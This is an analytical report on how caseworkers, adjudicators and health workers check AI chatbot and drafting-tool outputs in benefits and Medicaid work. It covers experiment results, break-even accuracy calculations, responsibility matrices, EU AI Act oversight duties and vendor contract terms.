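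Thirty-one caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion with each question, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, keeping the most helpful correct answer and, where there was one, the most plausible wrong answer, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at any of ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions) to 100%. The models are old, but the results are still useful because a newer model would fall nearer the top of this range.

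| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Average score | Gain over no chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49.0% | |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% | 27 points |

Even the worst chatbots helped caseworkers on average, but caseworkers did worse when a suggestion was wrong. On the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly 38% of the time without a chatbot and 18.5% of the time with a wrong suggestion.

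Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on the easy questions, meaning those that caseworkers mostly got right without a chatbot. Accuracy on these was 75% without a chatbot and 29.7% with a wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions were also very persuasive on four questions whose answers depended on details about the client, such as age or disability. Accuracy on those fell from 33% without a chatbot to 7% with a wrong suggestion.

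Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. After using a chatbot, they estimated what share of its suggestions had been correct, and their estimates had almost no relation to the actual share (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also followed a poor chatbot's suggestions about as often as a good one's. Caseworkers who had often agreed with the chatbot were more likely to agree with its next suggestion, and years of experience made little difference to accuracy.

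Inattention doesn't explain the results. About 37% of the participants failed an attention check midway through the test, but the others were just as easy to mislead. Those who passed answered 78.7% of the easy questions correctly without a chatbot and 23.9% when a chatbot suggested a wrong answer.

### How often a chatbot has to be right

A chatbot does more good than harm if it corrects more answers than it spoils. The accuracy this requires can be estimated from the results for individual questions.

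Suppose a chatbot is right on a share *p* of the questions. Caseworkers then see a correct suggestion with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability 1 − *p*. The chatbot breaks even when their resulting accuracy equals their accuracy without it:

*p* = (accuracy alone − accuracy with a wrong suggestion) ÷ (accuracy with a correct suggestion − accuracy with a wrong suggestion)

For all 35 questions, this gives (38.0 − 18.5) ÷ (72.9 − 18.5), or about 36%.

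| Questions | No chatbot | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion raises caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowers it by 45, so one wrong suggestion cancels out the gain from more than four correct ones. On hard questions, a correct suggestion raises accuracy by 45 points and a wrong one lowers it by only 9, because most caseworkers would have answered incorrectly without it.

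The 81% figure is rough because it rests on four questions. In one of the regressions by Gosciak and colleagues, the gain from correct suggestions on easy questions was small enough that it could be due to chance. If there is no gain, a chatbot that makes any mistakes cannot break even on such questions.

The calculation also makes three assumptions:

- **The chatbot's errors fall at random within each group of questions.** If it tends to be wrong where staff know the answer, it has to be more accurate than the table suggests.
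- **Caseworkers react to a suggestion in the same way whether the chatbot is good or bad overall.** This held in the experiment, where the chatbot's overall accuracy had almost no separate effect on their answers.
- **Losing a correct answer matters exactly as much as gaining one.** A service might reasonably disagree, since a client who hears "you don't qualify" may never apply. If each point lost counts as much as two points gained, the break-even rises from 36% to 53% overall and from 81% to 90% on easy questions.

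The 35 questions were harder than the full set of 45, which also lowers the threshold. Gosciak and colleagues' trend line for the scores on all 45 questions implies a break-even threshold of about 48%, slightly below the accuracy of the worst chatbot they tested.

Real chatbots already do better than that. The one that inspired the experiment, built by the company Nava, would have scored 76% to 82% on the tests the caseworkers took, far above the overall break-even point but close to the one for easy questions. Chatbots probably make fewer mistakes on easy questions, though. Of the 31 questions in the study that caseworkers found easy, only four had a wrong suggestion, compared with 20 of the 30 hard ones. The researchers' choices affected those numbers, so they are only a hint. A buyer should ask how accurate the chatbot is on the questions its own staff usually answer correctly, because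 an overall average won't show that.

The same arithmetic suggests caution about giving such a chatbot to eligibility workers. They have more training on SNAP than nonprofit caseworkers and deal with fewer programs, so more of the questions would be easy for them. A chatbot might therefore help them less often, and its errors might mislead them on more questions they would otherwise get right. Nobody has tested this with eligibility workers.

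### When caseworkers ignore good advice

Caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored 65% on the hard questions, though they could have scored 100% by copying it. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers began to fall behind their chatbot when its accuracy reached about 80%, and that the gap became large above 90%. They call this the "AI underreliance plateau", and they think that as chatbots improve, unused good advice becomes a much bigger problem than wrong advice.

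If a chatbot gave the right answer to 90 of 100 questions like the 35 above, the experiment's results suggest that caseworkers using it would get only about 68 right. They would still answer about 24 of those 90 questions incorrectly, and they would answer about two of the other ten correctly despite the chatbot's wrong suggestion.

On these figures, human review makes the answers worse, but that doesn't mean a service should drop its caseworkers or tell them to trust the chatbot. The participants couldn't check answers in the usual ways, such as opening a policy manual or asking the client another question. A real caseworker also has to work out what the client's question is. Nava's chatbot was right on 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions but only 76% when the researchers asked them in open form, often because it focused on irrelevant details.

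Telling staff to trust an accurate chatbot would probably raise their average score, but it would also make them less likely to notice the chatbot's remaining errors, which they are there to catch. A service that relies on staff as a safeguard should give them a quick way to look up the rule.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for questions with serious consequences, such as eligibility. That would prevent some harmful mistakes, but caseworkers on their own got only 22% of the hard questions right. If a question is hard and important, a ban leaves the client with a poor answer unless the caseworker has an expert to ask.

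### Nava's chatbot in daily use

Nava designed its chatbot for caseworkers to use while talking to clients. According to Nava Labs' *Assistive Chatbot*, the chatbot's answers include direct quotations from its sources so that caseworkers can verify the answers. The suggestions in the experiment had no such quotations.

Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report that the chatbot improves accuracy by an estimated 40% on average. This figure comes from the same experiment, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* repeats it, so neither is further evidence. The 40% is a relative gain. Caseworkers without a chatbot scored 49%, and those with one scored 21 points higher, or about 44% better. Reading the 40% as percentage points would make the chatbot seem nearly twice as helpful as it was. Chen works for Nava, which has an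 interest in the result.

The report also describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending it an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time.

One prompt a week may be close to what caseworkers needed. About half of the participants in the experiment said they came across a question they couldn't answer at least once a week, and the other half said this happened less often. Use was higher at organisations that do quick intakes than at those that work with the same clients for a long time, perhaps because new clients bring more unfamiliar questions.

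The pilot produced promising but inconclusive evidence that the chatbot eased the strain of the work. Too few people took part, and even fewer answered the final survey. Chen and colleagues conclude that such tools especially help newer staff, which is plausible, but years of experience had little bearing on accuracy in the experiment.

They also describe guardrails that prevent the chatbot from making up answers, including replying "I don't know the answer" when a question is out of scope. But a chatbot confined to approved sources can still mislead people, as the error rate of 15% to 24% on the study's questions shows. The chatbot may quote a real rule that doesn't apply to the client.

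### Unemployment adjudicators in Colorado

The closest evidence on officials who decide cases comes from unemployment insurance. In Colorado, a state adjudicator decides whether someone who has lost or left a job qualifies for benefits. If the worker and the employer disagree about what happened, the adjudicator writes to one or both with follow-up questions. This can take weeks, and forgetting a question can lead to another round of letters or a wrong decision.

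Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool for this step with the state and the US Department of Labor. One AI model reads the claim and suggests topics. The adjudicator chooses among them or adds instructions, a second model drafts the questions, and the adjudicator edits the draft. The state required all data to stay on its own system, so the tool used small Llama 3 models that could run there.

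Eight adjudicators tested the AI tool on 200 old claims by people who had quit their jobs. They worked with the tool one week and without it the next, so the researchers could compare each person's work with and without it. Two adjudicators handled each claim with the tool and two without it, producing 788 drafts in total. Six members of the state's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing which drafts involved AI.

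| | Result |
|---|---|
| Drafting time | 4 seconds shorter with AI, which could easily be chance |
| Number of questions | 4.3 with AI, 3.8 without |
| Quality of drafts | No clear preference |
| AI drafts that adjudicators used without changes | 22% |
| AI drafts that they discarded almost entirely | 1% |
| Effect of editing | Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts |

All eight adjudicators found the tool useful and half believed it saved time, so an agency that relied on a satisfaction survey would have bought it.

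A comparison with past work would also have been misleading, because much of the apparent improvement had nothing to do with AI. Reviewers preferred the unedited AI draft to the questions the state had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the original in 31%. But they also preferred what the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators had no backlog, and they may have been unusually skilled or taken more care because they knew someone would judge their work.

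The tool may have helped the weaker adjudicators. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with AI. Reviewers rated the work they did without it well below their colleagues'. That would matter to claimants, whose benefits shouldn't depend on which adjudicator handles their file. But the result covers only two people, and the researchers grouped adjudicators by what they thought of the tool.

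Magesh and colleagues found no evidence that adjudicators relied on the tool too much or too little. The editing figures show that adjudicators read the drafts and improved them, but an adjudicator can improve the wording of four questions without noticing that the draft lacks a fifth. Because the researchers didn't plant serious errors in the drafts, the figures don't show how many got through.

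These adjudicators seem to have done better as reviewers than the caseworkers in Los Angeles, and their task may explain it. They were experts in one program, they had the full claim in front of them, and a draft question doesn't tell anyone what to decide. Several of these conditions might be missing in Medicaid:

- A proposed denial gives the worker a conclusion to accept or reject, which may be much harder to resist than a list of questions.
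- Medicaid workers with a queue of renewals wouldn't have the time that the trial allowed.
- Much of Medicaid eligibility depends on matching records and meeting deadlines, whereas these claims turned on why somebody had quit.
- The trial measured the quality of questions. It did not follow cases to see whether decisions became more accurate or faster.

The resemblance is closest for medical frailty. When the woman in the invented case says she stopped working because she is short of breath, an eligibility worker has to find out what she can do and whether she has seen a doctor. Software could help by drafting those questions, but the worker would still have to read her answers before deciding. A state could test this on old cases, as Colorado did, and also check whether the new questions uncover exemptions the original worker missed.

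### A chatbot that sends questions to supervisors

India has nearly a million ASHAs, volunteer community health workers who visit pregnant women and newborns and advise families on vaccination and family planning. They start with three to four weeks of training. Their supervisors, auxiliary nurse-midwives, have 18 months of training and are often hard to reach because each covers several villages.

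*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that answers the health workers' questions in Hindi. The chatbot searches official handbooks and other approved material, and GPT-4 writes an answer from the results. If the search finds nothing, the chatbot tells the worker it has no answer and sends the question to several supervisors. It then combines their replies, using the most common answer, and asks more supervisors if there is a tie or fewer than three useful replies. Doctors approve everything that goes into its knowledge base.

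Supervisors don't have to check every answer, which saves them a lot of work but also means they never see the answers the chatbot got wrong. Before the main study, field staff from the partner organisation asked the chatbot 374 questions and judged its replies.

| Chatbot's reply | Number | Does a supervisor see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 273 | No |
| Accurate but incomplete | 17 | No |
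| Inaccurate | 9 | No |
| "I don't know" | 75 | Yes |

An error rate of 9 in 374 is low, and the team corrected errors it found. At that rate, though, 1,000 questions would produce about 24 inaccurate answers that went straight to health workers, while supervisors dealt with about 200 other questions. Many of those 200 wouldn't need medical knowledge, because most of the "I don't know" replies came from translation and transcription problems. For example, the software translated "ASHA" as "hope", its meaning in Hindi.

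Three of the nine inaccurate answers came from inconsistencies in government-approved documents, such as conflicting doses. A supervisor who checked one of these answers against the same handbook might have approved it.

Twenty health workers and 15 supervisors then used the chatbot for two months. In interviews, the health workers valued being able to ask basic or embarrassing questions in private. They generally trusted the answers, especially because the chatbot told them when it couldn't answer, and it became an authority for them and for the families they visited. It is sensible to trust such a chatbot more than one that always gives an answer, but that trust could also make workers less suspicious of its confident answers, including wrong ones.

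Most of the supervisors learned something from answering the forwarded questions. They also worried about the extra work and about being accountable for their replies, which is understandable when software merges several people's answers into one. A program that copies this design should pay for the supervisors' time and have someone with enough training check a random sample of the chatbot's answers to questions it did not forward.

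### Child welfare and peer support

Two studies from 2026 concern work in which much of what the worker knows never reaches the software.

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that was concerned about keeping some families involved for longer than necessary. Each family has a plan with goals, and caseworkers write notes as they go. The researchers used the language model Llama 3.1 to find the notes relevant to those goals, and compared its results with their own reading.

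The model could signal that a case was progressing or drifting from the plan, which might help a caseworker notice a gap. But the tools failed to detect developments that took social-work judgment to recognise, which was where caseworkers most wanted help. For example, a parent might attend every session of an anger-management course while the children grow more afraid of going home. A supervisor who reviewed only the cases that software flagged could easily miss such a family. Case managers who use AI to track care plans face the same risk, so they need time to review some of the cases it doesn't flag.

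*Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (Peng, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 service users at a New Jersey organisation. Peer specialists have had mental health or substance use problems themselves and help others with housing, food, benefits and recovery. The researchers used comics to discuss a proposed AI tool that would recommend resources.

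Participants saw possible benefits but said that generic recommendations often wouldn't fit local conditions. They also feared that the tool could damage trust and, over time, make peer workers less skilled. The workshops collected opinions and didn't measure whether peer workers catch the tool's mistakes. They might be good at catching local ones. Someone who visits a shelter every week will know that it stopped taking couples, even if the software's listing is out of date. Peer workers would lose some of this advantage if they relied on the software's list instead of visiting.

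Workers who see one output at a time can't detect some faults. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had language models rank homeless households in St. Louis by need, and found that the rankings varied between models and even between runs of the same model. A worker who receives a single ranking can't tell whether a second run would have ranked a household lower. An agency can detect this inconsistency by running the model several times.

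### Training, citations and confidence scores

Vendors and agencies often propose training to fix weak review. In Nava's pilot, the heaviest users worked at sites that took an active part in training and where managers and colleagues encouraged people to use the chatbot. So training may increase use, although motivated sites might have used the chatbot more anyway. The pilot provided no evidence that training helped anyone spot a wrong answer. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on AI, and faulty advice still misled them.

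Citations are more promising because they show the caseworker where to look. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research in which citations increased trust in a chatbot's answers, and they are now studying whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy. More trust alone could do harm if the answer is wrong and the caseworker takes a quotation as proof. A useful trial would include wrong answers with real quotations from the wrong rule and record how many caseworkers open the source. Participants in the experiment spent about 37 seconds on a question, which leaves little time to read a manual.

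According to Gosciak and colleagues, earlier studies found limited evidence that warnings work, and a general warning may make people distrust correct answers as well. In Los Angeles, where caseworkers already ignored many correct suggestions, more distrust could have lowered their scores.

Confidence scores can help people decide when to trust a tool, but they may not make decisions more accurate if the tool tends to get wrong the same questions that people find difficult. Such cues did help the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, but no comparable result exists for caseworkers. A confidence score would probably help caseworkers most on easy questions, where they might respond to a warning by relying on what they already know.

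Asking caseworkers to answer before they see the chatbot's suggestion might protect them from its errors on the same questions, and a colleague could then review the cases where they and the chatbot disagree. Gosciak and colleagues always showed the suggestion together with the question, so their results don't show whether answering first helps.

Form-filling tools need separate tests because checking a completed form is very different from judging a single answer about a rule. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* (2026) describes a Nava tool that searches an organisation's databases and fills in a benefits application while the caseworker talks with the client. The caseworker can correct the entries and must review and approve the application, which means noticing one wrong entry among dozens of correct ones while keeping up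 a conversation. The client knows the facts, so the caseworker could read the income and household entries aloud before submitting the form. Testing whether this catches more errors would require only fictional clients and a few planted mistakes.

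## Writing down who is responsible before the tool is used

Some wrong answers and wrong denials will get past the people who check them, so a service should decide before it starts who has to explain and correct each kind of mistake. If it waits until a member has lost coverage, the health plan, the public agency and the vendor will each have a reason to blame the others.

The usual way to write this down is a responsibility matrix, a table that lists who does each task, who answers for it, who gives advice first and who is told about it afterwards. The Coalition for Health AI recommends using one.

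### A matrix for the renewal calls

The plan should start with the tool's outputs, not the organisation chart. For the renewal calls in the invented case, it would list everything the voice agent can say or record and everything that can happen next, including a transferred call that nobody picks up. Anything on the list that could cause someone to lose care or coverage becomes a task. The organisation then chooses one post to answer for each task and checks that whoever holds the post can change the result.

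| Task | Who does it | Who answers for it | Who gives advice first | Who hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve what the agent says about renewals | Navigation manager | Plan's director of member services | State agency, some members | Navigators |
| Approve the symptom questions and transfer rules | Senior nurse, vendor's developer | Plan's medical director | Triage nurses | Director of member services |
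| Judge a symptom on a transferred call | Triage nurse on duty | Triage nurse on duty | On-call physician, if needed | Member's doctor |
| Confirm an exemption from the work requirement | Eligibility worker on the case | Eligibility worker on the case | Member's doctor | Member |
| Sign a denial or cut in home-care hours | Plan's medical reviewer | Plan's medical reviewer | Case manager | Member and provider |
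| Update the exemption rules in the state's software | Vendor's engineers | State Medicaid agency's policy director | Physicians, lawyers | Eligibility workers, health plans |
| Watch the agent's error rates | Auditors | Plan's quality director | Nurses, navigators | Medical director, state agency |
| Switch the agent off | Any nurse or supervisor can pause it | Plan's chief operating officer | Vendor, if there is time | State agency, affected members |

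A task that two people would both have to sign for is probably two tasks. The script, for example, takes up two rows because no single post could answer for all of it. The director of member services can tell whether the agent gives the right deadline, but not which symptoms need a nurse.

Two of the rows belong to the state agency. A health plan can't assign duties to the agency's staff by listing them in its own table, so the plan and the agency have to agree on those rows in writing.

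The triage nurse answers for the judgment on each call but should not have to answer for a queue of forty callers. A real table would have another row naming the plan's chief nurse as responsible for staffing the nurse line.

Switching the agent off can also do harm. A health plan that stops an agent like Kern Family's on a Friday can't hire enough callers by Monday, so some members will miss their deadlines. The chief operating officer needs a fallback, such as a text with the deadline and a phone number, plus calls from navigators to members whose coverage ends within two weeks. Sometimes the plan can keep the agent running and just stop it from asking one bad question.

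Whoever writes the plan can test the table by working through invented cases. Suppose the woman who is short of breath takes the call at seven on a Saturday evening. Someone has to find out if nobody answers the nurse line, and someone has to call her on Monday about the unfinished renewal. The table has no row for either task, so the plan needs to include both.

### Why "the team" is not an answer

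Suppose the agent has given 200 members the wrong deadline, and an alert about it arrives in the shared inbox of a six-person renewals team. Each of the six can reasonably assume that a colleague is dealing with it. If nobody does, all six can honestly say later that they thought someone else was. Making one post responsible for these alerts won't prevent every such failure, but one person will know that the alert is theirs to handle.

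"The human in the loop" is an even worse answer because it could refer to many people. The triage nurse, the eligibility worker and the medical reviewer are all humans in the loop, but the nurse can't grant an exemption and the eligibility worker can't change the transfer rules. A vendor that promised only a human in the loop could claim that any of them fulfilled the promise.

The table should list posts rather than names because people leave, but the plan also needs a current list of who holds each post, who stands in for them and at what hours. No senior person should have most of the rows. A medical director who answers for thirty tasks probably can't pay attention to many of them.

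### Duties that already come with the posts

Some people in the table have duties that the plan can't remove. Since January 2024, Medicare has paid for navigation through two sets of billing codes. Principal Illness Navigation is for people with a serious, high-risk condition, and Community Health Integration is for people whose care suffers because of problems such as housing or transport. A physician or other practitioner first sees the patient and then bills for the navigator's work. The navigator works under "general supervision", which means the practitioner directs and controls the work overall but doesn't have to be present. The navigator can work for an outside organisation under contract. The medical record has to show the time spent and what the navigator did.

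The practitioner therefore has to oversee a navigator who may be using a chatbot that the practitioner has never seen. A practice that bills these codes should have the practitioner approve what navigators may use the chatbot for and read a sample of the conversations. It also shouldn't bill for the software's time. Medicare's rules define the staff who do this work as individuals, so a voice agent's minutes probably don't count toward the hour a month that the basic codes require. The woman in the invented case has Medicaid, so the Medicare codes wouldn't apply to her, but her plan could copy the supervision arrangement.

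Professional bodies add their own duties:

- **Nurses.** The American Nurses Association's 2022 statement on AI treats technology as an addition to a nurse's knowledge and skill. Nurses stay accountable for their practice even when the technology fails.
- **Doctors.** Under the Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 guidance, a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.
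- **Social workers.** The National Association of Social Workers' code of ethics, in its 2021 revision, requires competence in the technology that members use in their practice. It doesn't mention AI by name.
- **Case managers.** The Commission for Case Manager Certification's code requires case managers who work for a third party, such as an insurer, to disclose that role. The nurse who assesses the woman's need for home care on behalf of her plan would have to do this.

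These bodies revise their texts, so the plan should state which edition it is based on and require a check for a newer one at least once a year.

The standards specify what professionals answer for but give much less detail on what employers owe them. For each post, the plan should therefore list what training the holder gets, how much time they have for each case, and what they may refuse to sign. Each entry should be specific enough that a reviewer can hold a manager to it, such as "Reviews up to 20 denials a day, with the full file, and may send back any that lack records" rather than just "Reviews denials."

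### Europe's duty to assign competent overseers

The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and organisations must tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

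Article 26 doesn't mention time, though "support" could include it. It also lets organisations arrange oversight as they like. A hospital might comply by assigning the work to a group of trained people without deciding which of them answers for what, so a European service would still need a matrix.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits, such as health care, and sorting emergency calls or patients. The European Commission has published examples in guidelines, which were still a draft according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

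| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether to grant a benefit | Yes |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application for care benefits | Yes |
| Ranks eligible people for limited home-care hours | Yes |
| Flags applications for a fraud check by a person | Yes |
| Summarises medical reports for a case handler | No, if the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports |
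| Matches people with support services and pre-fills applications | No |
| Classifies emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Assesses how urgent a mental health crisis is, by chat | Yes |
| Transcribes emergency calls | No |

The second row would probably cover a chatbot like Nava's if eligibility workers used it to decide cases. The row on summaries is riskier for an agency than it looks, because the exemption depends on the handler going back to the reports. If busy handlers decide from the summary alone, the agency no longer has a good reason to call the system low-risk.

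The Commission's examples place claims management in private health insurance outside the high-risk category, which for insurers covers risk assessment and pricing. A private insurer's claims software may therefore be subject to lighter duties than a city's program for ranking home-care requests, even though either could leave a patient without the same hours of help.

A navigation tool's risk category can also change when the tool takes on new tasks. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for health facilities by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), places appointment scheduling in the lowest-risk group and patient triage algorithms in the high-risk group. A scheduling agent that began sorting patients by urgency could therefore move from a category with almost no duties to one with the full set.

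These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for the listed uses, including benefits and emergency triage, now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Some systems already in use get a grace period, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Guides written before the change, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, still give the August 2026 date.

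The amendment also softened a separate duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The consolidated text of July 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still includes the duty to assign competent overseers.

The delay gives hospitals time many need. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Breaching the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

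### What the vendor's contract has to secure

The plan's quality director can't answer for error rates that only the vendor can see. The contract has to supply what the people in the matrix need:

- **Logs.** The plan or agency owns complete records of what the tool did in each case and keeps them after the contract ends.
- **Notice of changes.** The vendor gives, say, 30 days' notice before it changes the model or the rules, and the customer can test the new version first. Urgent security fixes can go in at once, with notice the same day.
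- **Audits.** Independent auditors can run their own test cases through the version that members actually use.
- **Repairs.** The vendor fixes its own faults for free by a fixed deadline, and identifies everyone whom the fault affected.
- **Blame.** The vendor can't disclaim its own errors on the ground that a human reviewed the output.

Buyers have a reason to keep notice of changes, though they may be tempted to give it up because it slows down improvements. If a plan tests its reviewers with planted errors in March and the vendor installs a new model in April, the plan knows little about how well those reviewers will check the new model. The new model may make fewer mistakes, but they may be harder to spot.

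The last term matters because vendors can easily use human review as a defence. A reviewer may fairly answer for missing a wage error that was visible on a pay stub. But if the software attached a stranger's wages to the file and hid the source, the vendor should answer for the error, no matter who signed the decision.

American buyers could usefully borrow the phrase "known limitations and failure modes" from the amended AI Act. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must generally tell it about these and give it technical access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a buyer should check whether a general-purpose model's terms forbid the use it has in mind.

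### The Senate's demands on Medicaid contractors

Most states rely on contractors to build and run the systems that determine Medicaid eligibility. In October 2025, four senators began an inquiry into Deloitte, Conduent, Gainwell Technologies and General Dynamics Information Technology (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Wyden, Sanders, Warnock Probe Medicaid Contractors*, 2025). In their letter to Deloitte, the senators wrote that thousands of eligible people are denied coverage each year because of faulty systems (Senate Finance Committee, 2025).

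A year later, three of the senators, all Democrats, asked the federal Medicaid agency to set tougher standards for these contractors. Liss and Pradhan (2026), in *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems*, also cite earlier KFF Health News investigations that found errors in Deloitte-run systems. These errors could cause eligible people to lose coverage and could take years to fix.

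EconoTimes' *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule* (2026) describes the demands, none of which is in force. The senators want quarterly reports on system errors, public access to contracts and performance records, and independent audits. They also want contractors to pay penalties when a system failure wrongly removes people from coverage, and to make repairs at no added cost to the state.

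The report also covered Maximus, which replied that it doesn't build or run the core systems in question. Deloitte said its payments don't depend on removing people and that government officials make the eligibility decisions. Conduent said it generally earns less when enrollment falls. None of the five companies gave the senators the contracts they had asked for, so outsiders can't check these claims about payment. The companies also didn't provide historical totals of the people their systems had referred as possibly ineligible.

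Deloitte is right about who makes the decisions, but the official who answers for a decision can't repair the code behind it and may not know the code is faulty. A responsibility matrix can make the state's policy director answer for the rules, while the contract requires the vendor to find and fix faults in the code by a deadline. The state still owes the member an explanation, but this arrangement lets it demand one from the vendor.

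The senators' penalties could backfire if they depended on the contractors' own error reports, because a contractor would save money by finding fewer errors. A state could charge less for a fault that the contractor reports promptly and much more for one that an auditor finds first. It should also penalise wrong approvals caused by the contractor's faults, or the contractor will have a reason to design its checks around only one kind of error.

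It would also help if vendors made repairs for free. Upturn's *Comments on Medicaid administration technology* says that payment disputes with vendors keep many states from fixing problems in systems already in use. It suggests tying payment to strong evidence that a system works for everyone who uses it to get benefits.

Healthcare Dive reported that ten companies, including Deloitte, Gainwell and Maximus, had agreed to provide services for the work requirement to states at low or no cost. A state that accepts such an offer may have little payment to withhold if the system fails, so it should insist on written penalties and repair deadlines before accepting.

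### What to record for each case

Even a good matrix is of little use if nobody can reconstruct what happened. Each case needs these records:

| Record | What it helps establish later |
|---|---|
| The member's own words, with the time | Whether she reported a symptom or a reason for an exemption |
| The tool's exact output, its version and the rules in force that day | Whether the software or the rule was wrong |
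| The data the tool used, with the date and source of each item | Whether it relied on old wages or on someone else's |
| What the reviewer's screen showed, which documents the reviewer opened and for how long | Whether the reviewer could have found the error |
| The decision, the name and post of the person who made it, and the reasons in that person's words | Who decided, and why |
| Each handover, with who passed the case on and who accepted it | Where the case got stuck |
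| Each notice sent, and any reply | Whether she had a real chance to object |

If the woman loses her coverage and her file contains only "not working", "denied" and an eligibility worker's name, the worker looks careless. With the full record, an investigator can see that the woman told the agent she was short of breath, that the agent recorded only "not working", and that the worker's screen never showed what she said. The director of member services, who approved the script, then has to explain why the agent left out her shortness of breath.

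Article 26 requires organisations to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is too short when a denial is disputed. For example, UnitedHealth stopped covering Gene Lokken's rehabilitation in 2022, and the court was still ordering it to produce documents in 2026. Federal rules require Medicaid managed care plans to keep grievance and appeal records for ten years, and a plan should keep the tool's logs for as long as it keeps the records of the decision the tool led to.

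Keeping this much creates privacy risks, because the recordings contain health information and a log of every document a worker opens can be used to monitor that worker all day. A plan can limit who may see the logs and use them to investigate errors and set staffing levels, without ranking individual workers by speed.

### When staff object

Many workers will see a responsibility matrix as a list of people to blame. They will object that naming their post makes them responsible for software they didn't choose, can't inspect and may not have time to check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The worker absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

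The objection is strong. The nurses' standard quoted above holds them accountable even when the technology fails, and an employer could easily cite it after a failure that no nurse could have noticed. A reviewer with one minute per denial isn't in a much better position. The American Medical Association's policy on AI likewise would place liability on whoever requires the use of AI in a way that prevents clinicians from reducing the risk.

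A plan can meet much of the objection by stating the conditions under which each person is responsible. Suppose an agency decides that an eligibility worker needs 20 minutes to review each proposed denial. If a manager then assigns twice as many cases as that allows, the worker records the overload, and the manager answers for errors that a 20-minute review would probably have caught. The worker still answers for ignoring a doctor's letter that was open on the screen. Workers also need to be free to refuse to sign without punishment, and they should help write the table, since they know which checks are impossible.

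Managers may worry that workers will blame the workload for every mistake. Some probably will, but managers can check the case records to see whether a worker who claims there was no time had five cases that morning or fifty. If managers refuse the condition because the agency can never provide the 20 minutes, they have learned before launch that its human review won't work.

An internal responsibility matrix can't change a professional's duties to a licensing board. A nurse who signs an unsafe decision can still face discipline, even if the matrix lists the nurse's manager as responsible for the workload. The power to refuse to sign therefore matters more to licensed staff than any promise about who will take the blame.

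## Correcting errors and deciding who is liable

A member who has wrongly lost her coverage needs it back before the health plan, the state and the vendor have agreed on whose fault it was, because that agreement can take years. People in Michigan whom a computer system had falsely accused of fraud waited nearly nine years for their settlement, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Whoever runs a service should therefore deal with an error in this order:

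1. **Protect the person.** Get her to a clinician if she may be ill, and stop any closure, cut or debt collection that hasn't taken effect.
2. **Restore the coverage or care**, back to the day it stopped, and sort out the bills from the gap.
3. **Find the others** whose cases went through the same rule, software version or batch of data.
4. **Establish the cause** from the case records.
5. **Assign responsibility** for explaining, repairing and paying.

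Someone has to save the logs on the first day, though, because a vendor's quick fix may overwrite the version that made the mistake.

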